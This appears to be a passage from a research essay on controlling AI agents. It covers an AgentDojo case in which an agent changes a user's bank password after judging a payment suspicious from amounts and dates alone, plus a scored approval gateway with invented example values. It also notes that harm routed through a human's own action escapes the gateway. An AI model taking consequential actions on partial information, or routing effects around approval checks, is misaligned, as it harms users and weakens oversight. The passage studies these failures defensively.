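One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The model looked only at amounts and dates, decided a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. Every value it had used was trusted, so the policy allowed the change. AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but the model had not read the descriptions that might have explained the payment.

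Checking labels or history would not have caught this, because the agent had permission to change the password and no attacker had influenced it. Muruaga also excludes whether a single authorised action is the right one. A person or a classifier can review the action, but both missed many overreaching actions in the tests on coding agents.

Since reviewers have limited attention, Muruaga reserves approval for actions that could do serious damage. The gateway scores each action from 0 to 1 on each of three factors: how hard it is to undo, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. It requires approval if the weighted sum of the scores exceeds a threshold.

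With invented values, equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, the invoice task might come out like this:

| Action | Hard to undo | Reach | Sensitivity | Score | Approval needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Send Dana the total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |
| Pay the supplier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |

The threshold expresses as a number how much harm the people affected will tolerate, which is the judgement that premise 5 requires. But the score covers only the action submitted to the gateway. If the assistant's message leads Dana to pay the supplier from her own account, the gateway scores the short email but not the payment, which never passes through it.
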